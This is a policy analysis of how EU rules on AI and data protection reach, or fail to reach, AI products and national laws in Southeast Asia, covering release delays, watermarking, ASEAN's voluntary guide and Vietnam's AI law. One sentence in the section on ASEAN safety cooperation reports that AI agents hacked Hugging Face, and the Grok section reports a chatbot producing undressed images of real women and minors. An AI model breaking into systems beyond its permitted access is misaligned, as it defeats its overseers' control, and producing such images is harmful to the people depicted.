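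GovAI counts 68 cases of delay or non-release. Its percentages imply about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so a model affected in both places seems to count twice. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three have no clear cause.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. Image, audio and live video features faced more difficulty than text features. The UK has much the same data protection law as the EU but had fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the rules apply to language models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute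 that policymakers should weigh such delays when they design AI rules (*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or the UK. But some of the strongest models went only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models, one of them widely available. GovAI therefore thinks that US national security policy may now be a greater obstacle to Europeans' access than European regulation. The same could be true for Southeast Asia, since export controls are aimed at foreign customers in general.

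The study is limited as evidence about Southeast Asia. It measures delays against US releases and doesn't cover Southeast Asia, so a model that reached Paris on time and Jakarta three months late would count as on time. All four companies studied are American. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the AI Office couldn't enforce them until August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later. The causes of the delays are also partly guesswork, because a company that lacks server capacity has an incentive to blame regulators publicly.

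More fundamentally, release dates don't show whether EU rules changed the models. If 89% of releases reached the EU at the same time as the US, developers were mostly selling one model in both places. That would be true whether they had built EU rules into the model for everyone or the rules had required no change to it. The delays are more informative, because they show that companies could keep a product out of Europe fairly easily and did so when a European rule was burdensome enough.

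### Meta AI and Apple Intelligence

Markeviciute notes that, depending on the product, companies blame the AI Act, data protection rules or the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for the largest platforms). Two well-known cases involve data protection rules and the Digital Markets Act.

Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, launched in Singapore in April 2024, in the first group of countries outside the United States. In June, the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, asked the company to delay training its models on European users' public posts. Meta then postponed the assistant in Europe as well. The assistant launched in the Philippines in October 2024, and Meta announced that Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam would follow within weeks. It launched in the EU in March 2025, at first only as a text chatbot.

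Southeast Asian users thus got Meta's AI assistant earlier and with more features. Europeans could use a form to object to Meta training AI on their posts. The right to object comes from the GDPR, and Meta offered the form only where the GDPR applied.

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for writing, images and notifications, launched in October 2024. Apple kept it off iPhones in the EU until the end of March 2025, saying that the Digital Markets Act's requirement that it open its systems to rivals could endanger users' privacy and security. Someone in Kuala Lumpur with a recent enough iPhone could use it from the start by setting the phone to American English. The update that brought the features to EU iPhones also added support for Singapore English.

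Indonesia banned sales of the iPhone 16 from October 2024 until April 2025 because Apple had not met the country's local content requirements. Customers in Jakarta therefore waited about as long as customers in Berlin, but for a reason unrelated to AI or Europe.

In both cases the EU rule led the company to make an exception for Europe, while Southeast Asia got the same version as the United States. Neither company changed its product in Asia to address the European objection.

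### Marks on AI-generated content

The duty to mark AI-generated output is a better test because it adds something to a product that companies could easily ship worldwide. Companies don't have to mark what their systems produced before the duty began in August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* of June 2026, a second voluntary code separate from the one for general-purpose models, explains how to comply. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drafted it as chairs and vice-chairs of its working groups. The law firm Cuatrecasas describes the code's approach as multi-layered, because each kind of mark fails in a different way. Digitally signed metadata, a record attached to the file, precisely identifies the tool that made it, but a screenshot removes this record. An invisible watermark slightly changes the pixels or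 the sound in a pattern that a detector can find, and it survives more handling.

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. A language model can usually choose among several acceptable next words, and the provider uses a secret key to make some of them very slightly more likely. A detector with the same key then checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. The method needs a fairly long passage and fails if the text is heavily rewritten. In August 2026 Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text. Uuk reports that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

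About 190 organisations had signed this code by the end of July, roughly half of them small or young companies, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta as providers, and Lufthansa and Lenovo as deployers. Meta signed this code after refusing the other code. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the decision as a continuation of the labelling that Meta announced in February 2024. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Meta and Google both warned of added regulatory complexity when they signed.

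A user in Manila who generates an image with one of the large American tools probably gets a marked image. But the companies began marking output before the EU required it. Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023 and later extended it to Gemini's text, and OpenAI began attaching signed metadata to its images in early 2024. Neither company limited its marks to Europe. OpenAI now uses both methods and has extended them to audio, according to 高. Chinese apps have another reason to mark their output, since China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

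An effect of the EU's marking rule would be easiest to see in text from companies that did not mark their output before 2026. Anyone could check by requesting the same essay from accounts in Frankfurt and Jakarta and running both through the provider's detector, if the provider makes one available. If both essays carry the mark, the rule has reached Indonesia, but if only the Frankfurt one does, the company has decided that a second version is worth the trouble. The risk of being caught without a mark in Europe may not weigh much in that decision, because 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for their supervisory authorities.

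A watermark that reaches users outside the EU still does little for the person who sees the image. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. In the EU, whoever publishes a deepfake must label it visibly. If a campaign team in Indonesia posts a fake video of a rival for Indonesian voters, the file may contain a European-style watermark, but viewers may see no label unless Indonesian law or the platform requires one.

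### Emotion recognition at work

The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace matters most to call centres. It covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under the Commission's guidelines on the banned practices, a call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices, but may track its customers'. The ban does not cover software that rates the mood of a written chat, because text is not biometric data.

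A vendor of call-centre software can turn off voice scoring of agents for clients with staff in the EU and still sell the feature to a call centre in Manila that serves American customers. Vendors seldom announce which features they disable by country, so the evidence for this is mostly the law and how easily a feature can be turned off.

Microsoft is a partial exception. In 2022 it withdrew the feature of its face-analysis service that was supposed to infer emotions, citing privacy and the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. The withdrawal applied to customers everywhere, including in Southeast Asia. The AI Act was still a draft then and may have influenced the decision, but Microsoft had sufficient reasons apart from it.

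### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. Grok produced the images, including some of minors. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines did so later that week.

X announced two changes on 14 January. Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for any user in any country. X would also stop Grok from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such pictures are illegal. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia conditionally lifted its own on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards.

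Southeast Asian users therefore got one protection that applied to everyone and another that depended on their own country's law. The EU's ban on such systems has applied only since 2 December. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the EU's law on online platforms in late January, two weeks after Indonesia and Malaysia imposed their blocks. Regulators in Britain, India and California were also pressing xAI, so nobody can attribute the worldwide change to a single government.

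xAI's signature on the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice did not help much here. The risks that the chapter names are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Sexual images of private people are a serious harm, but a different one.

The episode suggests that Southeast Asia does not have to wait for Brussels. Two governments that were willing to block a service, in countries with many users, obtained changes within weeks. The episode also shows how easily a company can now vary an AI product by country, since X set up its country-by-country restriction within about two weeks of the first complaints.

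### Open-weight models

Much of the AI that Southeast Asians build for themselves starts from a model whose weights anyone can download. The best-known regional family of models is SEA-LION, from AI Singapore. AI Singapore trained the first version from scratch in 2023, and has since taken models from larger developers and trained them further on Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and other regional languages.

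| SEA-LION version | Base models | Developers of the base models | Their position on the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (2024) | Llama 3 | Meta | Refused |
| 3 (2024) | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | Google, Meta | Google signed, Meta refused |
| 4 (2025) | Gemma 3, Qwen3 | Google, Alibaba | Google signed, Alibaba not on the list |

Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model from the technology group GoTo and the telecoms company Indosat, is also built on Llama and Gemma.

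The EU AI Act formally applies to these base models because Europeans can download all of them, which puts them on the EU market. But every base model in the table was released before 2 August 2025, so its developer has until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties.

The documentation a developer must provide then depends on the model's licence. Qwen3 has a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, so Alibaba is exempt from the documentation duties. Meta's licence for Llama and Google's terms for Gemma 3 restrict what users may do, and under the Commission's guidelines a licence with such restrictions doesn't count as free and open-source. Meta and Google therefore probably have to provide the full set of documents, even though people in Jakarta call all three models open.

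The AI Act's exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. If Alibaba or DeepSeek released such a model, the AI Office could order the company to withdraw it from the EU, but that would not remove the copies already running on servers in Jakarta.

Under the Commission's guidelines, fine-tuning would make AI Singapore a model provider only if it used more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original model. AI Singapore trained the Gemma 2 version of SEA-LION on about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Google had trained the original on about 8 trillion. Each token takes roughly the same computing power to process in the same model, so the extra training used about one-fortieth of the original computing power, far below the threshold. Even above the threshold, AI Singapore's documentation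 commitments under the Code would cover only the modification.

Meta has also used a licence to make a regional version. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the files were the same everywhere, but one paragraph of the licence denied people living in the EU and companies based there the rights to the models that can read images. A start-up in Bandung could build a receipt scanner on one of these models for free, but one in Lyon could not.

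The copyright chapter is the part of the EU's rules most likely to reach SEA-LION, through the base models that AI Singapore chooses next. Google has promised to keep its crawlers off sites that refuse them, so a future Gemma should lack text from those sites, and a SEA-LION built on it would start without that text too. Alibaba has made no such promise under the Code. Whether an Indonesian publisher can stay out of the region's own language model may therefore depend on whether AI Singapore picks Google's model or Alibaba's.

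## ASEAN's guidance on AI and where its ideas come from

On 2 February 2024, in Singapore, the digital ministers of ASEAN's then ten member states endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which advises companies on AI. A bank in Jakarta that followed the guide would keep a trained loan officer in charge of its loan tool and tell applicants that AI was involved. EU rules will require a bank in Frankfurt to do both from December 2027. Most of this similarity comes from Singapore, although it looks like European influence.

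### What the Guide asks of a bank

The Guide (ASEAN, 2024) is for organisations that build or use "traditional" AI for commercial purposes. This means AI that predicts, classifies or recommends. The Guide's seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Its practical advice covers internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations, and communication with the people affected.

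The risk assessment is in the part on human involvement. A company estimates how likely its AI is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, which puts the system in one of four boxes, from low on both counts to high on both. It then chooses one of three arrangements:

- **Human-in-the-loop.** The AI only recommends and a person decides. ASEAN's example is a doctor who makes a diagnosis with the help of a prediction.
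- **Human-over-the-loop.** The AI acts, and a person watches and can step in, like the driver of a car that mostly drives itself.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop.** The AI acts and nobody can override it, as with an app that recommends products.

Being refused a loan can do serious harm, so the Jakarta bank should put its tool in one of the high-severity boxes and let a loan officer decide. ASEAN warns that people who approve an AI's suggestions all day stop checking them, and it tells companies to make sure they understand what drove each suggestion. It also recommends giving applicants a way to ask for a review and explanations that an ordinary person can use. One of its examples tells an applicant that the loan would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower.

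ASEAN's advice is good, and in places more concrete than the AI Act. But it lets a bank in Jakarta rate the risk of its own credit-scoring tool, whereas EU legislators have classified credit scoring as high-risk. A bank that wanted to save money on loan officers could rate the harm of refusing someone a loan as minor.

The Guide also sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk, but a small flaw in its definitions leaves nothing in the medium category. A system is high-risk if the severity "and/or" the probability of harm is high, which covers three of the four combinations of high and low severity and probability. Minimal risk covers the fourth. Taken literally, the definition would make an app that often gives poor product recommendations high-risk, even though its mistakes hardly matter. ASEAN uses the same kind of app as an example of AI that can run with no human involved. A company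 can resolve this with common sense, but a legislature would have to fix the text before copying it into a statute.

ASEAN recommends that governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, subsidise tools for testing AI, and teach the public about AI. It does not recommend passing an AI law. It proposes that member states set up a working group, write further guidance on generative AI, and collect examples of organisations that apply the Guide.

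Nobody enforces the Guide, which has no supervisor, fines, register or certificates, and ASEAN states that it changes no one's legal obligations. If the Jakarta bank offers no review channel, it has disregarded ASEAN's advice, but it has broken the law only if an Indonesian rule requires one.

### The generative AI supplement

ASEAN released the promised guidance on generative AI on 17 January 2025 at the digital ministers' meeting in Thailand, according to the law firm Drew & Napier's *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics covering Generative AI released* (2025). This guidance has even less bearing on a bank's daily operations. ASEAN (2025) addressed its recommendations to policymakers at the ASEAN level, not to national governments, and framed each one as an area to "explore".

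Some of the ideas would help if ASEAN carried them out. It suggests a common list of what model developers should disclose to the firms that build on their models. The Singapore integrator that sells only in Indonesia has no right to that information under EU law, but it could at least cite a regional list in negotiations. ASEAN also suggests regional tests that reflect Southeast Asian languages and cultures, a shared understanding of what counts as an AI incident, and a division of responsibility between developers and users like the one in cloud computing, where the provider and the customer each secure their own part.

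### How ASEAN came to choose a voluntary guide

The EU had hoped for something closer to its own law. In 2023, officials from the EU and its member states held talks on AI rules with at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, according to *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*, a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld that July. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, wanted EU regulation to be "copied, applicable and mirrored", as had happened with the GDPR. Seven people close to the talks described a lukewarm response. Singapore preferred to see how the technology developed, and officials there and in the Philippines worried that hasty rules would stifle innovation.

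By then ASEAN was already drafting voluntary guidelines, as Reuters had reported in June. It had settled on guidance before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, which ministers adopted in January 2021, called for a regional policy to provide "best practice guidance" on AI governance and ethics.

In October 2023 Reuters obtained a confidential draft that was circulating among technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* says the draft asked companies to consider cultural differences between countries and had no category of unacceptable risk. An IBM executive was pleased that the draft matched NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries thought the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood the technology's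 benefits and harms. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU wanted similar principles and was "not seeking full harmonisation", which was much less than van Huffelen had hoped for in June.

The draft that the companies commented on already contained no bans, so their comments on it do not explain why there are none. The companies may have made their views known earlier, and the reporting does not rule that out.

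### A test for influence

A resemblance between an ASEAN text and an EU text is evidence of EU influence if the two share specific wording or structure, the EU text came first, and no earlier source that both sets of drafters could have used explains the match. Comparing texts this way misses influence that doesn't show in them. For example, European lobbying may have made ministers keener to finish the Guide.

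ASEAN's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's. It describes a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, with varying levels of autonomy. The OECD had used nearly all of this wording by 2019. The AI Act's definition is similar, but it also follows the OECD's, so anyone who compared only the ASEAN and EU texts would wrongly find a Brussels effect.

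Much of the rest clearly comes from Singapore. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), published a framework for companies in 2019 and revised it a year later as the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). The AI Verify Foundation later published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). CDO Magazine's *Singapore Publishes Model AI Governance Framework and AI Governance Playbook* (2024) lists its nine "dimensions".

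| Part of ASEAN's guidance | Closest earlier text | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Four headings of practical advice (2024) | PDPC's framework | Same headings and order, nearly the same descriptions |
| Questionnaire for companies (2024) | PDPC's self-assessment guide | ASEAN states that it adapted this guide |
| Kinds of bias in AI systems (2024) | A NIST paper on bias | ASEAN cites it for two of the six kinds |
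| Nine dimensions of generative AI (2025) | AI Verify Foundation's framework | Same nine in the same order |
| Meaning of "AI incident" (2025) | OECD work on incidents | ASEAN suggests using it |

IBM's comparison with NIST holds for the general approach, since ASEAN's guide and NIST's framework are both voluntary and built around risk. But ASEAN's guide is structured differently and does not use the four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) that organise NIST's framework.

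The ASEAN Guide's three levels of human involvement also come from Singapore. PDPC used the same three names and illustrated two of them with the same examples, the doctor and the product recommendations. A footnote in the Singapore text gives high-speed trading and driverless vehicles as cases in which keeping a person in the loop makes little sense, and the ASEAN Guide includes both in almost the same words. The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, had a similar scheme, but its levels were human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, with no level at which the human is out of the loop. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but uses none of these names.

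Some European ideas may have reached ASEAN's guidance through Singapore. In the foreword to the 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, the Singaporean minister credited feedback from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which wrote the EU's ethics guidelines, and from its OECD counterpart. It's hard to say who influenced whom, since Singapore published its first edition before the EU guidelines were final.

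The risk categories are less clear-cut. The AI Act and ASEAN both define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But Singapore's matrix uses the same two axes, and safety engineers defined risk that way long before anyone regulated AI, so this shared definition does not show that ASEAN borrowed from the EU.

The Guide's risk labels are slightly better evidence of EU influence. Singapore's matrix has four boxes and no named tiers, whereas "minimal risk" is the Commission's name for the bottom level of the AI Act. The Guide also says minimal-risk systems should be subject to "information and transparency obligations", an odd phrase for a non-binding document. The Commission's draft of the Act had a title on transparency obligations, and an ASEAN drafter working from a summary of that draft could easily have written the sentence. The evidence still isn't strong, because businesses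 commonly use scales of this kind. The accounting firm EY, one of the Guide's own examples, rates its AI models as high, medium or low risk.

The clearest sign of European influence is the name of one of ASEAN's seven principles, "Privacy and data governance", which is also the name of one of the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. The OECD's principles have no such heading. ASEAN lists the EU guidelines among the texts it consulted, together with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. So this looks like real EU influence on a very small scale, and the source is a set of voluntary guidelines that the EU wrote before the AI Act.

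The Act was law by January 2025, and ASEAN consulted it. The supplement lists 32 sources, of which one is the AI Act and five are by Singaporean bodies. ASEAN recommends alignment with ISO, NIST, the OECD and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and mentions the Act only in the list of sources.

Singapore probably had this much influence because it had a framework ready to copy. It had published the framework five years before the Guide, tested it with companies and written a questionnaire to go with it. Most other members had no equivalent, and a group that works by consensus often starts from a text that already exists.

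### Cooperation since the supplement

In January 2026 ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030, which succeeds the plan that called for the Guide. It is a programme for governments and gives no one authority over companies. ASEAN's digital economy agreement, by contrast, is a treaty.

ASEAN has also begun to cooperate on AI safety. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, promoted an ASEAN AI Safety Network, and the leaders backed it at their October summit. The supplement had proposed something similar, in which national AI safety institutes would exchange research and avoid duplicating each other's work. The need for this has grown since then. In January 2025 ASEAN reported a broad consensus that existing AI was not capable of escaping human control. Eighteen months later OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A network of this kind could help officials in Manila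 or Hanoi understand such an incident, but it couldn't order a developer to do anything about it.

In August 2026 a deputy prime minister of Vietnam called for common principles on AI. ASEAN had already published seven such principles two and a half years earlier, so he was probably asking for something firmer. Vietnam had a general AI law by then, and its companies would benefit if neighbouring countries adopted similar rules.

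### A rejection of the EU model or a floor for later laws

Many people at the time saw the Guide as a rebuff to Brussels. Reuters called the draft a setback for the EU's push for global rules. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* describes the Guide's light touch as a "notable deviation" from the AI Act. The council represents American companies, which have reason to welcome light rules, but ASEAN (2024) also advertised the Guide as "business-friendly" in its bulletin.

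The missing category of unacceptable risk is better evidence for this reading than the guidance's voluntary form. ASEAN could have advised companies against social scoring, or against reading workers' emotions from their faces, without any power to ban either, and the EU's draft already had a list of banned practices it could have borrowed. The voluntary form is poor evidence because ASEAN doesn't regulate companies directly in any field, and it had planned to issue guidance before the AI Act existed.

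On the other reading, governments can build binding laws on the Guide. Juwita (2025), in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*, reports that the 2025 recommendations are meant as a starting point for alignment among member states. The text of the 2024 Guide supports this reading, since it encourages authorities to refer to it when they make policy and says it does not override "any existing or upcoming laws". Indonesia's financial regulator, for example, could turn the advice on review channels into a duty for banks with a rule of a page or two.

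The second reading fits the text better, though the floor is low. The principles are too general to settle a dispute, and the most useful parts, such as the questionnaire, list what a company should consider without defining an acceptable result. A government that doesn't want to legislate can also cite the Guide as proof that it has already acted, which would make the Guide more like a ceiling. The effect will differ from country to country.

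### Evidence that companies use it

The Guide describes AI governance measures at six organisations: the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, EY, the Indonesian app company Gojek, the Singaporean health-technology start-up UCARE.AI, and two Singaporean public bodies. These examples show that such measures are workable in the region. Gojek tests a model against fixed benchmarks before it goes live, and UCARE.AI's tool for predicting hospital bills can show which factors produced an estimate. The measures were in place before the Guide was published, so they cannot be a result of it.

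The supplement's four examples are no better for this purpose. Accenture's internal programme started in 2022. PhoGPT and ThaiLLM are language models for Vietnamese and Thai, and Project Moonshot is a Singaporean toolkit for testing applications built on language models. Accenture's specialists also advised on the supplement, so the company's programme is hardly an independent example.

Nobody seems to have counted the companies that follow the Guide. The collection of examples that ASEAN proposed in 2024 would be a start, if it included organisations that could identify what they changed after reading the Guide. Even then it would be difficult to credit ASEAN with the change, because a bank in Manila that fills in ASEAN's questionnaire ends up with much the same file as one that used the Singaporean original in 2020.

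## National AI laws in Southeast Asia

ASEAN leaves binding rules on AI to its members, and few of them have written any. The legal scholar Han-Wei Liu counts one general AI statute in Vietnam, one draft act in Thailand and one consultation paper in Malaysia from 2025 and 2026, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026). Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines rely on older laws and voluntary guidance. Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026 and was the first of its kind in force in Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). It is therefore the best text for checking whether a Southeast Asian legislature has copied the EU's rules.

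### From the September draft to the December law

Vietnam passed two laws covering AI in 2025. The first, in June, was a law on the digital technology industry that included a chapter on AI. In late August, before that chapter took effect, the government told the Ministry of Science and Technology to draft a separate AI law. The ministry published a draft within about a month and took comments until 20 October. The National Assembly passed the new law on 10 December and repealed the older chapter.

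Vietnam's September draft followed the EU closely. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* (2025) describes four risk levels with a ban at the top, duties for providers of general-purpose models, extra duties for models with systemic risk, and fines based on global revenue. The draft also banned social scoring, police use of real-time biometric identification in public (with exceptions for serious crimes), and face databases built by indiscriminate collection, according to *Vietnam*, a summary by the law firm DFDL. All three bans have close counterparts in the AI Act.

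The final text, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains little of this. VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* describes another draft that appears to be an intermediate version. It still had an "unacceptable" risk level and fines of up to 2% of the previous year's revenue, but its banned uses, such as harmful deepfakes and fake content that endangers national security, were already close to those in the final law.

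| | EU AI Act | Vietnam's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Providers selling in the EU, deployers based there, and foreign companies whose output is used there | Anyone, Vietnamese or foreign, involved in AI activities in Vietnam |
| Risk levels | Four, with banned practices at the top | Three (high, medium, low) and a separate list of prohibited acts |
| Who classifies | The provider, using lists in the Act | The provider, using the prime minister's list; it notifies the ministry of medium- and high-risk systems |
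| Conformity assessment | By the provider for most listed uses; by an outside body for regulated products | By an outside body for systems the prime minister selects; otherwise by the provider or a body it hires |
| Foreign providers | Authorised representative for high-risk systems | Legal contact point for high-risk systems; a commercial presence or authorised representative if outside certification is compulsory |
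| General-purpose models | Four duties, and more for models with systemic risk | No duties; state investment in Vietnamese models |
| Banned acts | Nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Six groups of acts, including harmful deception with fake people or events, and disabling human oversight |
| Fines | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Left to a government decree |
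| Regulator | The AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other rules | The Ministry of Science and Technology, with other ministries and the provinces |
| Development measures | Mainly supervised test schemes and help for small firms | A state fund, shared computing power, AI clusters, vouchers and test schemes |

On paper, Vietnam's AI law is less demanding than the EU's on most points, but more demanding for medium-risk systems. If a hotel in Da Nang uses a chatbot that guests could mistake for a person, the chatbot's provider has to prepare a classification file and notify the ministry before launch. The EU requires only that guests know they are talking to a machine.

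Vietnam's law is also stricter on compensation. Unlike the AI Act, it requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate people injured by the system even if everyone followed the rules. The only exceptions are damage that the injured person caused deliberately, force majeure and emergencies. The deployer can recover the money from the provider only if they have agreed on that, so a Vietnamese bank has good reason to negotiate its supply contract carefully.

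Vietnam's AI law also regulates some uses of AI that companies don't control by selling the same product everywhere. Banks in Frankfurt and Hanoi might both have software with an override button, but the Hanoi bank would commit a prohibited act if it disabled the oversight mechanisms the law requires. The law does not specifically ban a call centre in Da Nang from measuring its agents' anger from their voices. The practice might still break data protection law, however, and the AI law prohibits using data for AI illegally.

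Ten of the 35 articles in Vietnam's AI law are about building up Vietnamese AI, compared with seven on classifying and managing risk. The state will help small firms pay for conformity assessments and will fund language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) describes schemes that give qualifying Vietnamese generative AI legal protection during testing. Important AI applications in essential sectors must run on national infrastructure once the prime minister has listed them, which could hurt foreign cloud companies.

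Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push with Tight State Control* reports that Vietnamese companies feared the law would bring delays and paperwork, while one analyst urged them to consider how much support they would get in return.

### Which parts came from Europe

Vietnam's definition of an AI system matches the AI Act's almost word for word because both follow the OECD's definition. Like ASEAN's definition, it is therefore not evidence of EU influence.

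The roles defined in Vietnam's law are better evidence of EU influence. Its definitions of a provider and a deployer are the same as the AI Act's except for small changes, whereas the OECD has only a general category of "AI actors". Vietnam also added a separate role for developers, which the EU does not have.

The most telling match between the AI Act and Vietnam's law is a small exception for artists. The AI Act requires a label on deepfakes but lets a film or artwork disclose them in a way that does not hamper "the display or enjoyment of the work". Vietnam's law has the same exception, under which labels must not obstruct "the display, performance, or enjoyment of the work". Vietnam's drafters are unlikely to have arrived at this wording independently.

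EU rules could have reached Vietnam's law through South Korea, which passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 and brought it into force in January 2026, five weeks before Vietnam's law took effect. The Korean act's exception for artistic works is very similar to Vietnam's. Both laws also combine industrial policy with regulation and put a science ministry in charge. The Korean act was an obvious Asian precedent for Vietnamese drafters who wanted a lighter law.

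Korean influence is a weaker explanation for Vietnam's rules on high-risk systems. Korea calls these systems "high-impact" and does not generally require a conformity assessment before use, while Vietnam and the EU both do. Vietnam may also have developed the similar structure itself, because its June 2025 law already combined support for an industry with rules for it. Even if Vietnam took the artists' exception from Korea, Korea adopted it after the EU did. The roles and the conformity assessment probably came from the EU, while the industrial policy could have come from Korea or from Vietnam's own practice.

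European companies also lobbied for a somewhat broader law, as Bradford's theory predicts. EuroCham, the European business chamber in Vietnam, recommended specific protection for children, clearer definitions of high-risk AI and duties for users. However, these requests were far from a campaign for the AI Act.

### The 46 high-risk systems

Vietnam's AI law defines high-risk AI in general terms, as systems that could do significant damage to people or the state. In practice, the high-risk duties apply only to systems on a government list, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The government issued the list as Decision 33 on 30 June 2026, with effect from 15 August.

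Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) lists 31 systems in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in court proceedings. The table compares some of them with the sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act and with the uses the Act bans.

| AI system | EU AI Act | Vietnam's list |
|---|---|---|
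| Scores people for loans | High-risk, even if a loan officer decides | High-risk only if it also decides on the loan without independent approval by a credit officer |
| Makes large bank transfers automatically | Not listed | High-risk if nobody checks the transfer first |
| Marks exams and ranks pupils | High-risk | High-risk |
| Reads pupils' emotions from their faces | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Probably high-risk, as biometric monitoring of learners |
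| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | Not listed |
| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | High-risk | Not listed |
| Controls traffic signals | High-risk if it is a safety component | High-risk |

The lending entry on Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems matters most for the loan tool. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) describes it as covering credit scoring and automated lending decisions that no credit officer independently approves. If the Singapore integrator sold its tool to a bank in Hanoi instead of Jakarta, the tool would be outside the list as long as an officer independently approved each loan. In Frankfurt, the same software will be high-risk from December 2027 whether or not an officer approves each loan.

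Many other entries have the same condition. A company can avoid the high-risk duties by adding a human reviewer, so the list will only work if officials check that the reviewer really decides. Indonesia's right to object to automated decisions has the same weakness. Tilleke & Gibbins describes the list's condition as "meaningful human review", so an officer who approved 400 loans an hour might not be enough. But the provider is the first to judge whether the review is meaningful, because it classifies its own system.

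Vietnam's entries on ethnicity and religion reflect different priorities from the EU's. The EU bans AI that infers a person's race or religion from biometric data. Vietnam lists systems that infer and classify people by ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes as high-risk, so a government office may use one after a conformity assessment. Other entries in Vietnam's list cover software that scores applications for ethnic minority programmes. These resemble the EU's Annex III entry on public benefits, which covers essential benefits for everyone.

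The two healthcare entries are narrow and not entirely clear. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, they cover robots and machines that treat patients without a medical worker confirming each relevant change, while *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (VGP, 2026), the government's own summary, includes systems that only assist surgery. Under either description, the list does not include software that reads X-rays.

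Ministries seem to have written the entries for their own fields. In a May letter, American businesses complained that several ministries had put numerical thresholds into the draft. This division of work would explain why transport has 31 entries and hiring has none. The EU's list also has gaps, but its drafters started from the rights that AI might harm, so they were unlikely to leave out employment.

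### The request for an 18-month delay

On 27 February 2026, two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect, CCIA (2026), an American association of technology companies, asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium, above all on certification and enforcement, because the country had not finished the implementing rules or built up the capacity to assess systems. CCIA cited delays of 18 months in the EU and 12 months in South Korea. The EU finally adopted a 16-month delay for the listed uses.

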